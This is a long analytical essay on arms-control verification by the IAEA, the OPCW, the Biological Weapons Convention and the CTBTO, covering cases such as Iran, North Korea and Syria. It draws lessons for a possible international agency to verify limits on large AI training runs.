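In 1997 the Board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and the environment to find traces of undeclared work. This lets the agency try to establish that the state has no hidden nuclear material, as well as check that the declared material is still there.

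However, the protocol is voluntary. The Board could not add these duties to existing agreements, so the agency had to ask each state again. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, which is a good result for a voluntary instrument. The states without one include some that worry other governments, such as Iran, which signed in 2003 but never ratified. The United States recently negotiated a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia that would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Such short notice would not have helped the inspectors in Iraq if the activity they needed to find was in a building they were not inspecting.

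### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council.

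North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it left the agency, then agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

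In this case, safeguards gave the world a warning more than thirteen years before the test, but the other states had no response that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb. In September 2026, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reminded members that North Korea's programme continues, according to ABC Color's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026).

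### Iran up to late 2026

Iran has remained in the treaty but still keeps inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades* explains that Iran had not cooperated with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June, according to what the Iranian outlet Tabnak (2026) presents as the text of an agency report. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

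In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Shorouk, Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. The Vienna Convention supports him, because it bars a state from using domestic law to justify breaching a treaty. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution critical of Iran, according to Tabnak.

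A new war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against but could not block the referral. Russia and China have vetoes in the Security Council, however, and used them that month against an American-backed panel of experts on sanctions, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports.

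Inspectors have since returned to one site, the Bushehr power plant. On 13 November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Nobody outside Iran can check whether material has been diverted, so this is not a finding that it has. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had not let them in since the strikes of June 2025.

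The agency is most worried about roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stock for seventeen months.

Iran says that the attacks led to both its denial of access and the breach the Board complains of, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It has a point about the bombed sites, which may be dangerous to enter, and a government under attack has reason to fear that an accurate account of its uranium would help a future attacker. But the Board's original finding came before the attacks, and Grossi says that Iran has also refused access to facilities that were not bombed, according to A News.

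Iran could also leave the treaty, which lets a party withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). Members of Iran's parliament have drafted bills for withdrawal, and a senior lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament would pass them quickly once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

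A government considering whether to open its data centres to inspectors will probably study the case of Iran, where inspection did not protect facilities from attack, though it did not cause the attacks.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed an international oversight body similar to the IAEA, and several leaders called for one again in 2026. Hatz found that the agency is one of the most frequently discussed models for governing AI, although most of the analyses she reviewed stress how poorly it fits. Some of its features fit much better than others.

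Supporters' best argument is that AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce physical input. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and a frontier model requires very many specialised chips, which come from few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives governments a control over hardware that they do not have over data or algorithms. Baker thinks that inspectors could reduce verification to a problem no larger than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they concentrated on chips and developed their methods early.

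Chips are harder to find than uranium, though, because they aren't radioactive. A trained model can also leak, which has no nuclear equivalent. A thief can copy its file and run the copy with far fewer chips than the training needed. Controlling chips would therefore work much better against secret training than against the spread of trained models.

An inspector could count chips much as the agency counts nuclear material. The hypothetical treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run that reached the threshold in that time would need about 32,000 chips. An AI agency could treat 32,000 chips as its significant quantity and aim to detect their misuse well within 90 days. But a developer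 with 320,000 chips could finish the same run in nine days, and inspectors who came once a month could miss it.

The nuclear figures are also fixed. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb next year, but a training threshold would have to be lowered regularly, as in the hypothetical treaty. Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they computed. Uranium at 4 percent is reactor fuel and uranium at 90 percent is probably for a weapon, but the same chips can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were used for, from records or from monitoring equipment on the chips. Hickey, another writer in the review, argues that states should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart so that verification becomes possible later.

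Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy is more pessimistic. He told Lenta.ru (2026) that verification is technically almost impossible, because advanced work may be secret, there are many users, and the technology spreads quickly into all kinds of systems. He was discussing calls for a comprehensive ban on AI. His objection is very strong against such a ban, but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which only a few sites could carry out.

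The exchange of civilian benefits for inspection transfers fairly well to AI. In "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from states that stay out. Many countries without a weapons programme accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar terms. However, companies already sell access to their models, and some release models that anyone can download, so an agency would have less to offer than a supplier of reactors had in 1957. Chips would be a better incentive, but they could also help the recipient build what the agreement forbids. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

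Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to an AI agreement than critics suggest. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran almost all nuclear work in the 1940s, but the agency has inspected privately owned nuclear plants for decades. The state accepts the obligation and then uses its own law to make the owner comply. An AI agreement could work the same way if states were willing to confront their most valuable companies.

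Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks AI companies might welcome international testing. They already let British and American government institutes test their models, and a certificate from an international body would reassure customers in other countries. He suggests that the UN start with a small evaluation unit and invite the companies to extend their voluntary agreements to it. This would need no new treaty, so it could start soon. But a company could withdraw at any time, and the unit would see only the models that the company chose to show it, just as inspectors in Iraq saw only the sites that Iraq chose to declare, even under a binding agreement.

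Accascina also makes the best historical argument for optimism. In 1953 two rival powers dominated nuclear technology and any arrangement between them looked impossible, yet the agency was operating four years later. He says that both sides had come to prefer "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity", but this overstates what they agreed to. Neither opened its weapons programme to the agency, and the five recognised nuclear powers still allow it to inspect only the civilian sites they volunteer. The agency mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

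The most serious difficulty with the analogy is that an AI agency following the nuclear pattern would inspect the countries with the least advanced AI but not the United States or China. It would have to inspect both to be useful, and the IAEA's history contains no example of leading powers accepting that. The same history does show that rivals can found an agency together and give it real work in other countries.

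AI is also developing faster than nuclear technology did. After Eisenhower's speech, states took less than four years to start the agency, another thirteen to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force, and 27 more to write the Additional Protocol. Critics say AI would be unrecognisable long before an agency had gone through the same stages. Supporters can reply that the IAEA adopted new cameras, satellite images and laboratory methods without changing its statute, and that an AI agency could have the power to revise its own technical thresholds. But revising thresholds would not give the agency more access. When the IAEA needed more access than states had agreed to, it had to ask each state again, and nearly thirty years later some still refuse. An AI agency would do better to get broad access rights in its first agreement, while states still want something in return.

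## The chemical weapons organisation and the missing biological one

A state accepts inspections by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the nuclear agency requires a separate agreement. Any other party to the convention can demand an inspection anywhere on the state's territory at short notice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a similar kind of weapon but has no inspectors. Both treaties deal with materials and equipment that also have civilian uses, as AI chips and models do, so the reasons states built an organisation for one and not the other are relevant to AI.

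### Negotiating the chemical ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies valued them less and a ban looked easier. In 1972 states finished the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections. In it they promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another twenty years.

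Inspection was the main obstacle, because the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In 1984 George Bush, then the US vice-president, presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Sceptics suspected that Washington was counting on a Soviet refusal. But in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle. American officials then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules.

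Trial inspections helped negotiators find a compromise. From the late 1980s, governments tested the draft procedures at chemical plants, and Britain also practised short-notice inspections at military sites. The trials suggested that inspectors could usually check for chemical weapons without seeing everything. The host could cover equipment, switch off computer screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random. Negotiators called this managed access and wrote it into the treaty.

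Chemical companies also helped. In the 1980s Iraq made mustard gas and nerve agents with equipment and ingredients from Western firms, which embarrassed the industry. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a ban, which cost its members very little because they did not sell nerve gas. It also advised the negotiators and helped to test inspections. In return, the companies got rules on confidentiality and inspections that they could accept.

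Meanwhile, in June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, agreed to stop production and give up most of their stocks, cutting them to 5,000 tonnes each. After the Gulf War, Bush, by then president, dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until other countries had joined. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it within three days of its opening in Paris in January 1993.

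### Starting without the largest powers

The convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, so no single state could delay it. The later treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until every state on a specified list has ratified it.

A preparatory commission worked in The Hague from 1993 to 1997, training inspectors, drafting procedures and preparing decisions for the members' first meeting. OPCW's *Preparatory Commission* archive holds its papers. When Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified, although they owned nearly all the weapons whose destruction the organisation would have to monitor.

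Hungary's ratification gave the US Senate a deadline of 29 April 1997. If the Senate missed it, the United States would have no seat on the first Executive Council. No Americans could be inspectors, because only citizens of parties can work for the organisation, and American companies would face limits on their trade. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Russia ratified it that November.

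The Senate attached 28 conditions. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but some had a similar effect. One bars samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A refusal would still breach the convention, but other governments know that the United States has reserved the option.

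The low threshold worked, but it was risky. If the US Senate had voted no, Russia might well have stayed out too, and the new inspectors would have had very few weapons to inspect. An AI agency that started without the United States or China would face the same risk.

### Trade limits on non-parties

The convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, and applies stricter checks to those that pose more risk (OPCW, *Controlled Chemicals*). The schedules also determine which chemicals member states may trade with non-members.

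| Schedule | Example | Sites open to routine inspection | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | All declared sites, which may make only small amounts for purposes such as research | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year | Exports need a certificate of peaceful use from the buyer's government |

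The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before their companies lost customers and suppliers. It also gave the US chemical industry a commercial argument for ratification. Industry lobbyists warned the Senate that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in sales, a figure opponents disputed.

Membership grew from 87 states when the convention entered into force to 193 by November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The only UN members that are not parties are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The trade limits probably contributed to this growth, especially among countries with chemical industries and no chemical weapons, but nobody can say how much. Most of these states had signed before they felt any pressure. The limits did not persuade Israel, which has a substantial chemical industry but puts its security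 concerns first.

An AI agreement could restrict sales of advanced chips in the same way. So few countries supply these chips that the limits could have a strong effect from the first day if the suppliers joined. If they stayed out, the members would mostly be cutting themselves off from the chips.

### The Conference, the Council and the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization* divides the work among three organs. All members meet yearly in the Conference of the States Parties, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget, elects the Council and appoints the Director-General. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide most questions.

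The Executive Council supervises the organisation between Conferences. Its 41 members are elected by region for two years. Sixteen of the seats should, as a rule, go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28, and no member has a veto.

The words "as a rule" do not guarantee a seat. Russia lost its place on the Executive Council by one vote in 2023 and has failed to regain it every year since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, while Poland got 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). A great power that expected similar treatment from an AI agency might refuse to join, and would probably prefer a board like the nuclear agency's, where the most advanced states keep their seats without an election.

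The Technical Secretariat, led by the Director-General, employs the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. Members share most of the costs according to the UN's scale of contributions, but a state that owns chemical weapons normally pays for destroying them and for verifying the destruction. An AI agency could likewise charge states for inspecting their large data centres.

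### Declarations and routine inspections

The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Inspectors use the schedules only to decide where to look. A state therefore can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison, although inspectors may take longer to find it. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban on certain uses with a separate, narrower list of what developers must report.

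Each new party sets up a national authority to deal with the organisation and makes its first declarations within 30 days, according to *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. These cover any chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The party then reports every year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires national totals for production, processing, consumption, imports and exports. The secretariat can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and a gap may reveal a mistake or a missing shipment.

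Inspectors watch the destruction of weapons at declared sites, often continuously, and visit a selection of declared civilian plants. A Schedule 2 plant normally gets 48 hours' notice. The inspectors compare its records with its equipment and stocks, look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and may take samples. They also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a flexible plant could switch to making more dangerous ones.

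### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections would not find a secret factory, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages states to ask for an explanation first, which the accused state must give within ten days. But a state can demand an inspection without taking this step.

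The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Council, with the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention and votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

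This rule makes an inspection much harder to block. If each inspection needed majority approval, the accused state would look for friendly states to vote against it or abstain. Under this rule, it has to find 31 states willing to say openly that the accusation is an abuse.

The host must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. In the meantime, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site. Managed access applies once they are inside, and their final report must describe how well the host cooperated.

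A state can remove a few documents in four and a half days, but it will struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a factory. A data centre would be easier to clean up, because its operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files within minutes. Inspectors watching the gate would not see data leaving by cable. An AI agency would therefore need much faster access or records that the operator could not alter.

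No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might find nothing, and could expect a request in return. The 1980s negotiators meant the procedure to be used, though supporters can argue that it deters cheating even if it never is. After so many years without a request, the first would look like a serious political attack. An AI agency could avoid this by carrying out a few short-notice inspections every year, chosen partly at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

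### The record since 1997

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Despite the delay, inspectors had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons, which the nuclear agency has never had the chance to do.

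Weapons that states abandoned abroad are a separate problem. Japan left large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War and has missed four deadlines for destroying them, according to the Chinese delegation, quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

The organisation has also updated its rules. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the schedules did not list. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a simplified procedure for technical changes, which take effect for everyone if the Council recommends them and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the Conference decides, and a two-thirds majority can bind the objector, so states that joined consented in advance to being outvoted on technical details.

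Members did not silently agree to add the Novichoks under the simplified procedure, so the question went to the Conference. In November 2019 members approved two additions to Schedule 1 by consensus, one proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one by Russia, which Britain blamed for the Salisbury attack. The new lists took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. That is quick for a treaty, but an AI agency would need to revise a training threshold faster.

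Syria has been the hardest case. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the US count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But chemical attacks continued. The UN and the OPCW set up a joint team to identify the attackers, and Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

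Britain then asked for a special session of the Conference. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could do this and that the Conference was rewriting the treaty by vote. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion partly supports this objection, because a majority cannot create powers that an organisation lacks. But the supporters probably had the better legal case, because Article VIII expressly requires the Conference to review compliance and to act when a state breaks the rules, and it is difficult to review compliance without asking who broke them. Founders of an AI agency could avoid this dispute by stating in the treaty whether its staff may name violators.

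The new team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2020 the Council demanded that Syria declare its remaining weapons and cooperate with the investigators, as HSToday reported. Syria did not, and in 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights. It could not go further, because Article VIII does not allow the organisation to expel a member.

Syria changed course only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors could not enter before. By October Syria had regained its rights, as the FCDO noted in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th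 Executive Council*.

The inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons Assad declared, but he kept others for more than a decade. Any party could have requested a challenge inspection in that time, but none did.

Britain accuses Russia of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian troops. The convention forbids using these agents as a method of warfare. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls on the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies breaking the convention.

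### The biological treaty's failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and had 189 parties by May 2025. A party that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to offensive work.

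In 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide for declarations, visits and investigations and create an organisation to run them. In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July. The United States also opposed any further effort to negotiate such an agreement (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*).

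Mahley's main argument, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the chemical model does not work for biology. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, so a state that fails to declare one raises suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Even the most intrusive inspections American officials could imagine would not have produced reliable information.

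He also said that visits would endanger secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment can show a competitor what makes it efficient. The United States had the largest declared biodefence research programme and feared that inspections would expose its weak points. American drug companies had long opposed routine visits, unlike the chemical companies ten years earlier.

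Weeks later, journalists revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether a terrorist could do the same. The factory supported Mahley's claim that such plants are easy to hide. It also gave critics reason to suspect that Washington was protecting its own secret projects.

Other American experts disagreed with the decision. Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, had explained the government's policy to a House subcommittee earlier that month. At the same hearing, James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the original convention, said that even an imperfect protocol would improve American security. Most governments at the talks wanted to finish the protocol, and more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had said the chairman's text should be the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the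 Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

The protocol might have failed anyway. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes how Russia tried to define permitted quantities of dangerous germs, which would have let a state hide a weapons programme within the legal limits. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran and others demanded an end to export controls, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse inspections on national security grounds. Every state had to agree, so any of these demands could have blocked the text.

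Ward was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks and had an interest in spreading the blame, but he cites the other delegations' papers. His account is compatible with the count by Pearson and colleagues, because states can welcome a text as a basis for decision and still insist on changes that others will not accept. The United States ended the negotiations, but it is unclear whether they were otherwise about to succeed.

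### A small office and unfinished talks

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no organisation. In 2006 its parties created an Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, with three staff. It now has four, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. The unit prepares meetings and collects voluntary reports, but cannot inspect anything.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which put verification back on the agenda. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, the support unit counted 93.5 percent of the draft text as agreed or close to it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance, but on verification it mostly sets out what states might discuss later.

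The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without agreement. Individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

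### What the comparison means for AI

Technical difficulty partly explains why there is no biological weapons organisation. As Ward points out, a few kilograms of a biological agent could harm thousands of people, and the equipment to make it might fit in one room. The largest AI training runs are much more like chemical production, because they need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, in data centres that are hard to hide. But a small team can modify or run an existing model on rented chips, which is closer to the biological problem. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, more of the dangerous work will move out of the large sites, so an agreement on AI would be easier to verify if states made it early.

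Technical difficulty cannot explain everything, though, because American policy changed much more than the science did. The first Bush administration blocked negotiations in 1991, arguing that inspectors could not verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but negotiated anyway because it thought more openness would discourage cheating. The second Bush administration rejected the result. The three administrations differed mainly over whether partial verification was worth its drawbacks.

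Commercial secrecy was one obstacle to biological inspections. Chemical companies also had secrets, but they helped to design inspections that protected them, and they expected to lose trade if their country stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty. AI developers have a harder problem because their most valuable secrets, including the trained models themselves, are on the machines that inspectors would want to examine. Managed access and technical means of checking a run without reading its data would help, but the companies would have to help develop them.

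Lack of political will best explains why there is no biological weapons organisation, and it is the most serious obstacle for AI too. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely decided to give up chemical weapons before the treaty was finished. In the biological talks, several governments were suspected of having the weapons that inspectors would look for, and the United States thought it had more to lose than to gain from inspections. The leading AI states have not decided to give up anything, and each wants its own developers to stay ahead.

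AI companies may not support an agreement the way chemical companies did. Some of their leaders have asked for international oversight, which is more early support than drug companies gave the biological protocol. But the chemical industry backed a ban on products it did not sell, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the main product of the companies whose help inspectors would need.

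## The nuclear test ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, including those that a state calls peaceful. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and 188 states have signed it. But it cannot enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. A preparatory commission in Vienna has meanwhile built a worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. Most people call the commission the CTBTO, after the organisation it is preparing, which will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

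### Why 44 states must ratify

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which adopts texts only by consensus. Most diplomats thought they could leave the clause on entry into force until the end, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed account by the disarmament research group ACRONYM.

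India, Australia and many others wanted the treaty to enter into force after a set number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia, Britain and China, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that it also require ratification by the eight states they thought able to test: the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. A state that gives up testing loses a way to develop new weapons, and it does not want a rival to keep testing.

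India, China and Israel objected to wording that singled them out, so the negotiators looked for a longer list that included all eight. Britain suggested the 37 countries that were due to host certain monitoring facilities. In response, India withdrew its facilities from the network. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, then chose the states that had taken part in the Conference's 1996 session and had a nuclear power or research reactor. The resulting list of 44 includes Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. India could not remove itself from this list by a similar withdrawal.

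India had already said that it would not sign a treaty that let the five powers keep their weapons without a timetable for giving them up. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, also indicated that India would let the others go ahead if they did not make its ratification a condition for the treaty to enter into force. They kept that condition, and India vetoed the text in August 1996. Australia took it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three. Ghose told the Assembly that with this condition "this Treaty will never enter into force", as ACRONYM records, and thirty years later it still has not done so.

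The states that have ratified can do little about the entry-into-force clause. They can hold a conference about every two years to discuss how to speed up ratification, but it decides by consensus and cannot waive the condition. Some delegates were already calling it a "handwringing conference" in 1997. The fourteenth met in New York in 2025 and issued a call for further action, which CTBTO (2026) describes as resounding. Nor can states bring the treaty into force by amending the clause, because Article VII lets them propose amendments only after entry into force (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

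### The nine missing states

The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which reduced the number of ratifications among the 44 states from 36 to 35.

President Clinton was the first to sign the treaty, but the US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Its main concerns were whether anyone could verify the ban and whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests, according to The News International's *CTBT the unfinished agenda*.

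Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the United States, which has never ratified the treaty. The legal effect was small because the treaty had not been binding on Russia. Russia is still a signatory and still runs its 32 monitoring facilities, the last of which was certified a month after the withdrawal. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Moscow also promised not to test unless the United States did. But the withdrawal showed how easily a state can take back its consent before a treaty enters into force. A party to the treaty would have to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had forced it to leave. Those rules did not apply to Russia because the treaty has no parties yet.

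North Korea conducted the most recent nuclear test, in 2017. In January 2026 the CTBTO said the world had gone longer without a nuclear test than at any time since 1945. But governments have begun to talk about testing again. In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions or only missiles. He has repeated the idea several times, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Washington accuses China of testing in secret, which China denies, and Russia says it will respond if the United States tests. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would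 follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

By November 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive tests, and it is unclear whether resuming them would break the law. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory commission, says that signing already commits a state to the treaty's object and purpose. Iran told the commission that month that Trump's remarks violated this commitment, according to Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*. But under the Vienna Convention the commitment ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not join, and American lawyers could cite the first Trump administration's statement that it would not seek ratification.

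### What the commission built

The commission can operate without the treaty because the signatories created it by a separate resolution in November 1996. The resolution gave it the standing of an international organisation. A state becomes a member by signing the treaty, so the United States and China belong to the commission and help to pay for it. The chemical weapons organisation also began as a preparatory commission, but that commission finished its work in four years.

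The first meeting broke down over the budget and the senior jobs. The second, in March 1997, set up a secretariat in Vienna and agreed on $28 million for the first nine months. Some governments saw no hurry because they doubted the treaty would take effect soon, and Japan had warned during the negotiations that paying for a commission would not be worthwhile if the treaty took unreasonably long to do so. The members have still kept paying, and the budget in recent years has been about $130 million a year.

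The organisation spends most of its money on the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. The negotiators listed the location of almost every station in the treaty's protocol. ACRONYM gives the planned numbers and estimates how much of the system already existed in March 1997. Some of it did, partly because scientists had been testing a seismic network for years.

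| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | In place, March 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground, with data sent continuously | 50 | 64% |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, with data sent on request | 120 | 32% |
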